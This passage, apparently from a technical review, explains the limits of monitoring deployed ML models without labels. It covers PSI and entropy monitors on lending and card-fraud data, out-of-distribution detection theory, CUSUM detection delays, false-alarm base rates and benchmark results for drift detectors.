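The proof also assumes that the model does not change. When a provider releases a new version, P(Ŷ|X) can change, and a monitor may detect this in the outputs, but it is still unclear whether the change is harmful.

Suppose the bank runs its old and new models on the same 1,000 applications, and they disagree about 100 of them. For each applicant, one decision is right (approve those who would repay, refuse those who would default), so in every disagreement exactly one model is right. The difference in accuracy is

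P(new right, old wrong) − P(old right, new wrong),

and both terms concern only the 10% of cases where the models disagree. The new model may therefore be anything from 10 percentage points better to 10 points worse. The comparison limits how much harm the update can have done, which is useful, but it doesn't reveal the direction. And if the two models agree on every applicant, the update did no harm, but both may still be wrong about the same people.

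Some new outputs, such as empty replies from a chatbot, are obviously bad even without labels, but an engineer who recognises them as bad is applying a standard for how the system should behave, not just comparing versions.

### Artificial faults in real loan data

Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 through Lending Club, an American online lender. Solozobov trained a simple model (a logistic regression) on the 2008 loans and left it unchanged. The monitors then compared each later year with 2008.

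Two of the monitors used the population stability index (PSI), a distance that is common in banking. It sorts cases into groups and compares the current share pᵢ of each group with its baseline share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The shop's customer questions went from a 50%, 30% and 20% split to 40%, 30% and 30%, which gives a PSI of about 0.06. A common rule of thumb sets the alarm at 0.2, and the study used 0.25. Two of the study's four monitors used PSI, one on the inputs and one on the model's scores. The third measured entropy, or how undecided the predictions were, and the fourth measured how far the distribution of the model's confidence had moved.

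Solozobov ran the monitors on the real data and on three altered copies. In the first copy, random noise blurred three inputs, including income. The second had the same noise, but the study also reversed the recorded outcome of some loans, so that a repaid loan counted as a default or the other way round. The third had reversed outcomes and no noise. The alterations grew stronger until 2013, when the readings were as follows:

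| Data | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Entropy | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in the inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| No noise, 25% of outcomes reversed | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Over the ten years, noise in the inputs raised their PSI by up to 1.84 and the PSI of the scores by up to 0.92. In 2013, though, it slightly lowered the other two readings, which made the data look less alarming. Reversing the outcomes did not change any monitor's readings in any year, with or without noise.

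This result had to be zero, because the monitors read the inputs and the predictions, and the study altered a column that none of them reads. Any other result would have meant an error in the software, such as outcomes leaking into the monitored data. Solozobov therefore calls it a structural verification, although the abstract also lists it among the findings. It is a sound check of the test set-up, but not evidence of how often pure concept drift occurs in lending. The second and third rows are more useful in practice. They show that a monitor can react to the visible part of a change and give the same reading whether or not a fifth of the outcomes have also changed.

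Even on the unaltered data, the PSI of the inputs was 0.51 in 2009, twice the alarm threshold, and all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012. From then on, the combined alarm score was at its maximum, so adding noise couldn't raise it. The noise changed the score only in 2011. To tell the artificial damage from natural drift, the study subtracted the readings for the unaltered data. A real lender can't do this because it has only one version of each year's data. Solozobov acknowledges this and describes the frozen 2008 model as a stress test, since a lender would normally retrain.

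It is also unclear whether the alarms on the unaltered data were false. The share of loans that defaulted rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but none of the study's four evaluation measures shows whether the model's predictions had worsened.

### The same test on card payments

The companion preprint applies the method to 590,540 online payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov used the first 30 days as the baseline and made artificial changes to five later periods. A change counted as detected if it lowered a combined monitoring score by more than 0.05 compared with the unaltered data.

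| Change | Periods in which the score reacted |
|---|---|
| Noise in the inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and altered fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last scenario the study relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate, until only 0.2% counted as fraud. The model went on flagging the same payments although fewer and fewer of them were fraudulent. Its F1 score dropped to 0.008 in the final period, compared with 0.142 on the unaltered data, and the monitors gave the same readings as if nothing had happened. (The model was weak from the start, with an F1 score of 0.133 in the baseline period.)

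The relabelling changes both P(Y|X) and P(Y), the overall rate of fraud, so it isn't only concept drift. This doesn't affect the monitors, because they don't use the labels. The proof therefore implies the zero in both datasets, and their agreement doesn't strengthen the case. The "5 of 5" result again depends on a comparison with unaltered data, so it shows that the score is sensitive to noise, but not that an engineer would have recognised the alert as a fault.

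### Estimating accuracy without labels

Mougan Navarro, citing work by Garg and colleagues from 2022, considers it infeasible to estimate how many errors a model makes without observing them, unless additional assumptions are made. Any record of inputs and outputs is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, because the right answer could match the model's output always, never or some of the time. Past labels don't narrow this range, because the relationship between inputs and right answers, P(Y|X), may have changed since.

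Assumptions do narrow it. Suppose a model was right for 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, and the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50%. If accuracy within each group has stayed the same, overall accuracy has dropped from 92% to

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 87.5%.

This estimate needs no new labels. But if a change in the tax rules has meanwhile reduced accuracy for the self-employed to 60%, true accuracy is 77.5%, while the estimate is still 87.5%.

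A more cautious assumption gives a range instead of a single figure. If the bank assumed that the default rate for any type of borrower moves by at most 2 percentage points a year, it could conclude that the overall rate lies between 3% and 7%. In the downturn the true rate was 10%, and the bank could not have told from the applications that its assumption had failed.

Methods that rely on a model's own confidence have the same weakness. They assume that the stated probabilities are correct, for example, that 5% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% will default. In the downturn, such a method would keep reporting 5%. Solozobov warns in the companion preprint that such estimates typically overstate performance during concept drift, when engineers most need them to be right.

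### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many faults begin with inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as questions about a product the shop has just introduced. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection, and a detector that could do it could at least pass them to an employee. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigates when such detection is possible in principle.

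In Fang and colleagues' setting, the detector learns only from familiar examples. In use, it must classify familiar inputs correctly and recognise unfamiliar ones, with the two mixed in unknown proportions. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

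Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any pair of distributions. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could come from either distribution. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.8 and 1.8. If 10% of incoming inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything between 0.8 and 1 as familiar misclassifies 2% of all inputs, while rejecting it all misclassifies 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both situations, and the detector has to treat the overlap the same way in both. In at least one of them, it will do much worse than it could have. More training data of the same kind won't change this.

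Fang and colleagues prove that the task can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both distributions. For detectors based on standard neural networks, they find that it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Chatbot messages of limited length meet that condition, but there are so many possible messages that the result offers little practical reassurance.

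Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that any finite set of examples leaves gaps. A gap may contain ordinary inputs that the sample happened to miss, or it may be where out-of-distribution inputs will appear. A detector that rejects everything in the gaps as a precaution also rejects many ordinary inputs.

They also relax the definition of success by letting the number of training examples needed depend on the pair of distributions, whereas the strict definition requires one number that is enough for every pair. The following table shows what engineers must know in advance for the proofs to apply, assuming in every case that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

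| Further knowledge | How the detector works | Weaker version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No method works in general | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Accepts whatever lies within that distance of a training example | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known limited size |
| A limit on how abruptly the density of one of the two distributions can change | Accepts small areas around the examples, or areas where examples are dense | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
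| The familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes, and no single point or boundary holds a concentration of them | Accepts whatever lies between training examples | Yes | No |

The minimum distance is the clearest example of how such knowledge helps. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 1 unit away from familiar ones, the detector can accept everything within 1 unit of a training example, because all of it must be familiar. As examples accumulate, these areas cover more of the familiar region, and the detector rejects fewer familiar inputs by mistake.

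The impossibility theorems rule out only a detector that works for every conceivable pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors perform reasonably well on common benchmarks, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations.

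However, the theory is optimistic for a changing system because it assumes that the familiar inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. This assumption fails when normal behaviour drifts.

A model can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs. In the downturn, the applicants had the same distribution of incomes, debts and credit histories as earlier borrowers. Any score based on their application forms would distinguish the two groups no better than chance (an AUROC of exactly 0.5), so even the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs could not have warned the bank.

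## How do delay and false alarms limit detection?

Many faults change the measurements, so a monitor can in principle detect them. But measurements also fluctuate by chance, and a monitor needs time to collect enough evidence to tell a fault from a fluctuation. Engineers can shorten this delay by lowering the alert threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, studies how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms.

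### The CUSUM detector

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. As the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, it requires two distributions, one for normal behaviour (f₀) and one for faulty behaviour (f₁). Each new observation x gets the score

ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)),

which is positive if x is more probable under the fault and negative if it is more probable under normal behaviour. The detector adds the score to a running total W and sets the total back to zero whenever it would become negative:

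new W = max(0, old W + score).

The detector raises an alert when W reaches a threshold. Without the reset, W would become large and negative over a long healthy period, and a fault would have to cancel that out before the detector could raise an alert.

Suppose the online shop calculates a figure, x, every hour, scaled so that it normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault would raise the mean to 1. If the data are normally distributed, the score for each hour is x − 0.5. The fault begins in hour 4.

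| Hour | Measurement | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.7 |

None of the last three measurements would be remarkable in a healthy system, but together they begin to suggest a fault.

### How long detection takes

A threshold of ln(g) is enough to keep false alarms at least g observations apart on average, because in healthy data the evidence from any given starting point has at most a 1 in g chance of ever reaching ln(g).

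How fast the total rises after a fault depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of faulty from normal behaviour, written D. This is the average score of an observation from the faulty system, or in other words the average amount of evidence that one observation provides. If the total has to reach ln(g) and rises by D per observation, the delay is roughly

ln(g)/D.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as g becomes very large, no detector with the same g can do substantially better than this in the worst case. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's definition of delay, which assumes that the fault begins when it would take longest to detect.

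For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, D is half the square of the shift in the mean. If g is 10,000, or about 14 months of hourly measurements, ln(g) is 9.21. A shift of 1 then gives D = 0.5 and a delay of about 18 observations. A shift of 0.1 gives D = 0.005 and a delay of about 1,840 observations, or 11 weeks, so a shift one-tenth the size takes 100 times as long to detect.

The false alarm rate affects the delay much less, because the delay depends on g only through its logarithm. Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only 50%.

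The formula applies in the limit of large g and can be far off for small shifts. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, simulated CUSUM with g = 1,000. Detecting a shift of 1 took 10.5 observations, close to the 13.8 that the formula predicts, but detecting a shift of 0.1 took 243 instead of the predicted 1,382. For g = 10,000, a finer approximation that reproduces both simulated results gives about 15 observations for the large shift and 605 for the small one, so the small shift still takes about 40 times as long to detect.

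All these delays are counted in observations, so their length in time depends on how often the monitor measures. For one small shift and g = 10,000, *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) reports a CUSUM delay of about 105 observations. This delay is less than two minutes if the monitor measures every second, but more than three months if it measures once a day.

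### Weak proxies slow detection

D also depends on what the monitor measures. In the earlier hospital example, a disease spread from 5% to 10% of patients, and the share with a fever rose from 14% to 18%. If the monitor recorded true diagnoses, D would be 0.021, and the formula would give a delay of about 450 patients for g = 10,000. If it recorded only fevers, D would be 0.0062 and the delay about 1,490 patients. Using fever as a proxy makes detection more than three times slower, even though the fever rate responds to the change exactly as expected.

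Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, study how to detect outbreaks of dengue fever. They convert the output of a model that predicts whether a patient has dengue into the score that CUSUM uses, so the detector requires no confirmed diagnoses. A more accurate model gives a score closer to the ideal one. The method assumes that the disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. Evans and G'Sell explain that assumptions of this kind are standard because arbitrary changes in data with many variables may be impossible to detect.

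### When nobody knows exactly what is normal

CUSUM needs f₀, the distribution of the data when the system is behaving normally. *Quickest Change Detection* describes the assumption that engineers know f₀ as often reasonable, for instance when changes are rare or there is time to estimate it beforehand. Both conditions may fail in a system that keeps changing.

The theory can still apply when normal behaviour changes over time. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, recounts how he extended the result in 1998 to data in which each observation depends on earlier ones and the distribution varies over time. The long-run average evidence per observation then replaces D. But the engineers still have to know the rule by which normal behaviour varies. An unpredictable shift in what customers want is therefore a problem, though a daily cycle that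 the engineers can describe precisely is not.

Robust detection deals with this uncertainty by allowing a range of distributions for both normal and faulty behaviour. Unnikrishnan and colleagues look for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay among those that stay within the false-alarm limit for every permitted normal distribution. Under certain conditions, that detector is an ordinary CUSUM designed for the normal and faulty distributions that are closest to each other, called the least favourable distributions.

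Suppose the shop's hourly figure can have any mean from 0 to 0.1 while the system is healthy, and a fault raises the mean to 0.15. A mean of 0.1 can be healthy, so the detector can count only the 0.05 above it as evidence of a fault. The formula gives a delay of about 7,370 observations, compared with 820 if the engineers knew that the healthy mean was exactly 0.

| Healthy mean | Mean under the fault | D | Delay by the formula | Finer approximation |
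|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.15 | 0.01125 | 820 | 336 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 605 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.00125 | 7,370 | 1,480 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | Never found | Never found |

With the finer approximation, the uncertainty makes detection about four times slower rather than nine. The last row doesn't depend on the approximation, because a fault that moves the mean from 0 to 0.08 produces data that the engineers have declared normal. This is the identification problem again.

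Uncertainty about the fault itself is less damaging. In a simulation with g = 1,000, Unnikrishnan and colleagues kept the healthy mean at 0 and varied the shift caused by the fault from 0.1 to 3. They compared a CUSUM designed for the true shift, a robust CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1, and a detector that estimates the shift from the data.

| True shift | Shift known | Designed for 0.1 | Shift estimated |
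|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

Not knowing the size of the fault roughly doubled the delay at worst, and every fault in the range was still found.

They also tested detection when both normal and faulty behaviour were uncertain, by assuming a small proportion of observations could come from any distribution. With a proportion of 0.5%, the robust detector took 11.3 observations to find a shift of 1, compared with 10.4 for a detector that knew the exact distributions. With 5%, the figures were 15.1 and 9.1. So a robust detector can still detect a large fault quickly when a little of the data is unexplained.

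Much of the research concentrates on uncertainty about the fault. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) allows for a family of faulty distributions but assumes the fault-free one is known. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) also design their method for uncertainty about the data after the change. Their detector can make only one of several measurements at a time and has to limit how often it uses each, which resembles the choice between a cheap automatic metric and an expensive expert review.

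### When a harmless change resembles the fault

Engineers may know that a particular harmless change is likely, such as the rush of returns after Christmas. They then want a detector that ignores it and still finds the fault. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, assume that either the fault or the harmless change may occur, and that the engineers know the distribution of the data in each case. They prove that for large g the delay of any detector is at least about

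ln(g) / min(D₁, D₂),

where D₁ is the divergence of the fault from normal behaviour and D₂ its divergence from the harmless change. The detector can therefore be no faster than the harder of the two comparisons allows.

Suppose a fault raises the shop's figure by 1 and the Christmas rush raises it by 1.2. D₁ is 0.5, but D₂ is only 0.02, because the two effects differ by 0.2. The bound rises from 18 observations to about 460. If the rush and the fault had exactly the same effect, D₂ would be zero and the bound would be infinite.

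In this example, an ordinary CUSUM that compares the fault with normal behaviour fails because its total rises by 0.70 per observation on average during the rush, and it raises a false alarm after about 13 hours. A CUSUM that compares the fault with the rush also fails. A fault of 1 is closer to normal behaviour than a rush of 1.2 is, so the total rises by 0.22 per observation in ordinary weeks.

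Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two comparisons. Their simpler detector first checks for any departure from normal behaviour. If it finds one, it starts the second comparison and raises an alert only if that comparison also indicates the fault. For large g, its delay is at most about twice the theoretical minimum. Another version saves time by running both comparisons together, but resets the second comparison whenever the evidence for any change falls back to zero.

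In practice, the fault and the harmless change may both occur, in either order. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* gives the example of a motor bearing that can be idle or active and healthy or broken. An accelerometer measures its vibrations, which depend on both conditions. Here the detection delay depends on the smallest divergence between any broken state and any healthy one.

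That smallest divergence can be large if the fault and the harmless change affect different properties of the data. In one of the paper's simulations, the harmless change moved the mean from 0 to 2, while the fault raised the variance from 1 to 10. Each observation after the fault provided at least 3.34 units of evidence on average, so about three observations would be enough for g = 10,000. A harmless change causes long delays mainly when it resembles the fault, not just because it is large.

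### Why more traffic may not help

Tiny faults can be hard to find even in large AI services that handle millions of requests a day. A fault often affects only a small share of requests, and the unaffected ones dilute its effect.

Suppose 5% of requests to a chatbot normally lead to a complaint. A fault affects 1% of requests and doubles their complaint rate to 10%. The overall rate becomes

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 10% = 5.05%,

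an increase of only 0.05 percentage points. The random error in a rate measured from n requests has a standard deviation, or standard error, of √(0.05 × 0.95/n). If the monitor raises an alert at 3 standard errors above the usual rate, the fault has a 50% chance of triggering it once 3 standard errors equal 0.05 points. This takes about 1.7 million requests.

A large service might receive that many in a day. However, the calculation assumes that the underlying complaint rate would otherwise have stayed at exactly 5%. Suppose that it also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, because different customers ask different questions. The engineers can average over several days, and if the daily movements are independent, the standard deviation of the average over n days is 0.2/√n. For three times this to equal 0.05, n has to be

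(3 × 0.2/0.05)² = 144 days.

This figure assumes unlimited traffic. With 1.7 million requests a day, it would be 145 days, and ten times as many requests would shorten that by less than one day. More traffic makes the measurement of each day's complaint rate more precise, but the rate still varies just as much from day to day.

Real movements are often not independent, because unusual days tend to come in runs. If 80% of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the engineers need nine times as many days as they would if the days were independent, or about 1,300 days (three and a half years).

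If the rate wanders without returning to any fixed level, averaging can make the fault harder to detect. Suppose each day's rate equals the previous day's rate plus a random step with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After 144 days, the average will typically have moved by about 1.4 points, which is 28 times the fault's effect of 0.05 points. Comparing each day with the day before doesn't help much either, because the fault affects only one of these differences. It provides about 0.03 units of evidence on that day and none afterwards, while CUSUM needs 9.21 units for g = 10,000.

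The engineers can detect the fault much more easily if they monitor the affected group separately. If the fault affects only customers with one version of the shop's app, their complaint rate jumps from 5% to 10%. About 170 requests from this group are enough for the same 50% chance of an alert, and daily movements of 0.2 points hardly matter. But the engineers don't know in advance which group to examine. With ten app versions, ten languages and ten product types, there are 1,000 combinations to monitor, each of which can raise false alarms.

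### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that checks 1,000 metrics every hour makes 24,000 checks a day. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the engineers receive

24,000 × 0.001 = 24 false alarms a day,

or 720 in a month of 30 days. Suppose there is one real fault a month and the monitor always catches it with a single alert. Then only one alert in 721 is genuine, although each check gives the right answer at least 99.9% of the time.

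Most alerts are false because faults are rare compared with checks (a low base rate). An alert from such a monitor is very strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a fault by 1,000, but that only raises them from about 1 in 720,000 to 1 in 720. For half of all alerts to be genuine, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of a false alarm per check to about 1.4 in a million.

Chen and colleagues point out that false alarms also take up engineers' time. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the 720 false ones take 120 hours a month. After hundreds of false alerts, engineers may start to dismiss alerts without looking at them, which is known as alert fatigue. If they ignore half of all alerts, they will also miss about half of the faults the monitor detects.

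### What better thresholds can and can't achieve

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. If the measurements are normally distributed, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check corresponds to a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations, and a rate of 1.4 in a million corresponds to 4.7. The resulting loss of sensitivity depends on the detector. The table compares the average delay when the monitor judges each hour separately with the delay given by the CUSUM formula, assuming that a fault raises one metric by one standard deviation and that hourly fluctuations are independent.

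| Method | 720 false alarms a month | 1 false alarm a month |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour judged separately | 55 hours | About a year |
| CUSUM | 14 hours | 27 hours |

With CUSUM, the engineers can remove nearly all the false alarms while only doubling the delay. Base rates are therefore much less of a problem for a detector that accumulates evidence, if its model of normal behaviour is right.

In a changing system, however, CUSUM also raises alerts for harmless shifts. If each of the 1,000 metrics has one lasting harmless change a year, engineers receive about 83 alerts a month for these changes alone, compared with one for a real fault. Raising the threshold further would mostly delay these alerts rather than prevent them, because the evidence for a lasting change keeps growing.

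Engineers can also rank the alerts and investigate only the most extreme ones. If they have time for two of the 24 false alarms a day, this amounts to raising the threshold from 3.1 to about 3.8 standard deviations. A fault that shifts a metric by 3 standard deviations would then have a 22% chance of being investigated in any given hour, compared with 46% if they investigated every alert. Ranking is better than a higher threshold only if it uses other information, such as how much harm a fault in that metric could do or whether there was a recent release.

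Another option is to combine metrics, since a serious fault often affects several at once. With 1,000 independent metrics and an hourly false alarm rate of 0.1% for each, an average of one metric per hour exceeds its threshold by chance. If the monitor raises an alert only when at least six do so in the same hour, the number of false alarms drops from 720 a month to about one every two months. But some faults affect only one metric, as when a stale product index changes only the number of transfers to employees. The monitor will miss such a fault in more than 99% of hours, because five other metrics would have to exceed their thresholds by chance at the same time. Metrics in a real system are also not independent, so a rush of customers after Christmas can shift dozens of them together and trigger a false alarm.

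## How well do drift detectors do in tests?

The statistical theory gives detection delays for detectors that already have a good description of normal behaviour. To find out how detectors do without one, researchers test them on recorded or artificial data. To score the detectors, they need to know when each change happened, but real data rarely include this. Detectors have found large, sudden changes in artificial data almost perfectly, but on more varied or realistic data they have missed many changes, raised many false alarms, or both. Most of the tests measure drift or accuracy, so they don't show whether a detector would have caught a fault.

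### The Window Dilemma

Most drift detectors compare a newer window (stretch) of data with an older one that serves as the baseline. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector reports depends on how it divides the data into windows, and may not match what has changed in the world. For example, a shop's website may have few visitors at night. A detector with 12-hour windows could report drift every morning and evening, while one with whole-day windows would report none from the same data.

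Their own example is a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. The engineer wants to compare the start with the end, but a detector needs more than one observation of each, so it divides the 100 steps into two windows. If the climb is smooth, the windows look like this:

| | Mean of older data | Standard deviation | Mean of newer data | Standard deviation |
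|---|---|---|---|---|
| True start and end | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Cut after step 10 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 5.5 | 2.78 |
| Cut after step 50 | 2.5 | 1.76 | 7.5 | 1.76 |
| Cut after step 90 | 4.5 | 2.78 | 9.5 | 1.04 |

A cut near one end gives one mean that fits that end well and another that fits the other end badly. Wherever the cut falls, the two means differ by 5, half the true difference.

To measure the full size of a sudden change, a detector has to split the data where the change happens. Suppose the mean jumps from 0 to 1 after step 80 and the detector splits 100 observations in the middle. The newer half then holds 30 observations from before the jump and 20 from after it, so its mean is only 0.4. Some detectors, such as ADWIN, try many split points to avoid this problem.

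A detector might well raise an alert in all these cases, and Gower-Winter and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that the alert describes the two windows, which may poorly represent how the system behaved before and how it behaves now. Their argument is weaker against detection itself, because if nothing has changed and the observations are independent, two windows differ only by chance wherever the data is split, and a statistical test can limit how often chance causes an alert.

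Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection ill-posed, mainly because engineers can seldom verify a reported drift. Without a record of when real drifts happened, researchers often retrain a model after each alert and check whether its accuracy improves. But better accuracy doesn't prove the detector found a drift. In many data streams, consecutive cases tend to have the same right answer, so a model that has just learned from the latest cases does well whether or not there was a drift. A detector that raises alerts often may score well simply because it causes frequent retraining.

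### Eleven data streams

To see whether detectors are useful in practice, Gower-Winter and colleagues tested them on 11 recorded data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 cases each. For each case, a model makes a prediction and then receives the correct answer.

The tests combined four detectors with two simple models. DDM and ADWIN track the model's errors, so they need labels. D3 and IBDD use only the inputs. D3, for instance, trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raises an alert if the classifier succeeds. After every alert, the model starts learning from scratch.

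Other models in the comparison ignored drift. Some started again at fixed intervals. Others were random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on the answer, retrained at fixed intervals on either all past data or only the latest batch. The comparison also included two trivial rules, one that repeats the last right answer and one that always gives the most common answer so far.

The table shows percentage accuracy on six of the streams. "Tree" is a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as labelled cases arrive.

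| Method | Electricity prices | Forest types | Insects (sudden changes) | Weather | Ozone | Rialto Bridge images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last answer | 84.8 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 68.1 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| Most common answer | 57.4 | 56.6 | 17.7 | 69.8 | 92.3 | 10.0 |
| Tree, no detector | 80.2 | 79.7 | 54.9 | 72.6 | 92.3 | 27.3 |
| Tree with DDM | 86.1 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 71.4 | 92.1 | 41.5 |
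| Tree with ADWIN | 83.9 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 44.5 |
| Tree with D3 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 59.4 | 72.2 | 92.4 | 55.8 |
| Tree with IBDD | 86.1 | 87.0 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 92.0 | 36.1 |
| Tree restarted at fixed intervals | 86.0 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 72.6 | 92.8 | 53.9 |
| Adaptive Random Forest (has detectors) | 88.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 92.3 | 72.8 |
| Forest retrained on the latest batch | 81.9 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 91.6 | 80.3 |
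| Forest retrained on all past data | 78.2 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 79.1 | 92.6 | 81.3 |

On the forest data, repeating the last answer beat every other method in the study. On the ozone data, always giving the most common answer came within half a point of the best result. The ozone results look weak when measured by Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. The tree without a detector had 92.3% accuracy but a kappa of 0, and the highest kappa of any method was 0.29, from the rule that repeats the last answer. High accuracy on such streams is weak evidence that a model works well, and even weaker evidence that a detector does.

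Detectors helped the tree on several streams. D3 raised its accuracy on the Rialto images from 27.3% to 55.8%, but restarting the tree at fixed intervals, with no drift detection, did nearly as well. On the insect data, fixed restarts did much worse than any detector. The tree restarted every 60 cases, so it had to relearn six classes about 880 times. A longer interval might have done better.

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of detector. The Adaptive Random Forest, which uses detectors to decide when to replace its trees, had the best median rank, but it could learn from each label immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues then put it on the same schedule. On each of the 11 streams, one of the two retrained forests beat both the Adaptive Random Forest and another forest without detectors. The forest retrained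 on all past data won on eight streams and the one retrained on the latest batch won on three. Engineers would have to choose between these two in advance, so the fairest comparison is between just one of them and the Adaptive Random Forest. The forest retrained on all past data beat the Adaptive Random Forest on eight streams and lost to it on three.

This is good evidence that regular retraining can keep a model accurate without a drift detector, provided that labels arrive soon. But the experiment measured accuracy after the models had adapted. It had no list of faults and didn't count missed changes or false alarms, so it isn't evidence about how well detectors catch faults. By the paper's own argument, accuracy can't show whether a detector found real drift, so low accuracy can't show that the detector missed it. Regular retraining also can't replace an alarm, because if a broken data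 pipeline started to supply wrong labels, the retrained model would learn them.

Gower-Winter and colleagues want drift detectors to describe where and how the data have changed, because knowing only that a change has occurred gives an engineer little to act on.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers can count a detector's mistakes if they know when the data changed. In such a test, a false alarm is an alert when the data has not changed, whether or not anything is faulty. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) compared detectors by their false alarms, missed changes and delays. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) did the same with a collection of 2,760 artificial streams. Each stream with a change had exactly one, which was sudden, gradual or incremental. All nine detectors tracked the errors of a Hoeffding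 tree, so they had the advantage of immediate labels. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Detector | False alarms per stream without a change | Changes detected | Alerts that were correct | Average delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 3.8 | 34.5% | 7.4% | 2,192 |
| Page-Hinkley (a relative of CUSUM) | 12.5 | 72.2% | 5.2% | 1,867 |
| HDDM | 41.8 | 76.6% | 1.7% | 1,271 |
| DDM | 2.7 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 2,168 |
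| EDDM | 62,914 | 95.2% | Under 0.01% | 15 |

EDDM raises alerts almost constantly, so some of them fall just after a change, which makes it appear to detect nearly every change at once. ADWIN had the highest share of correct alerts, but it still raised 12 or 13 false alarms for each correct one. Small changes were harder to detect. ADWIN detected 39% of the changes that transformed a whole class of cases, but only 22% of those that affected part of a class.

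In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 publications on drift detectors that use no labels, but only ten described a suitable detector clearly enough to program. They tested seven of these detectors on 11 real data streams. They could count mistakes on only one stream, the insect recordings with five sudden changes, because no other stream had both known times of change and stable periods in between.

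They ranked the detectors by the mean time ratio:

(average time between false alarms / average delay) × (1 − share of changes missed).

A higher value is better. For BNDM, a detector that missed no changes, the ratio is 4,927/146.4 × 1 = 33.7. The table shows each detector at its best setting, with times measured in cases.

| Detector | Mean time ratio | Time between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed |
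|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 104.6 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| BNDM | 33.7 | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| SPLL | 31.2 | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| CSDDM | 10.6 | 2,328 | 220 | 0% |
| OCDD | 7.9 | 3,348 | 340 | 20% |
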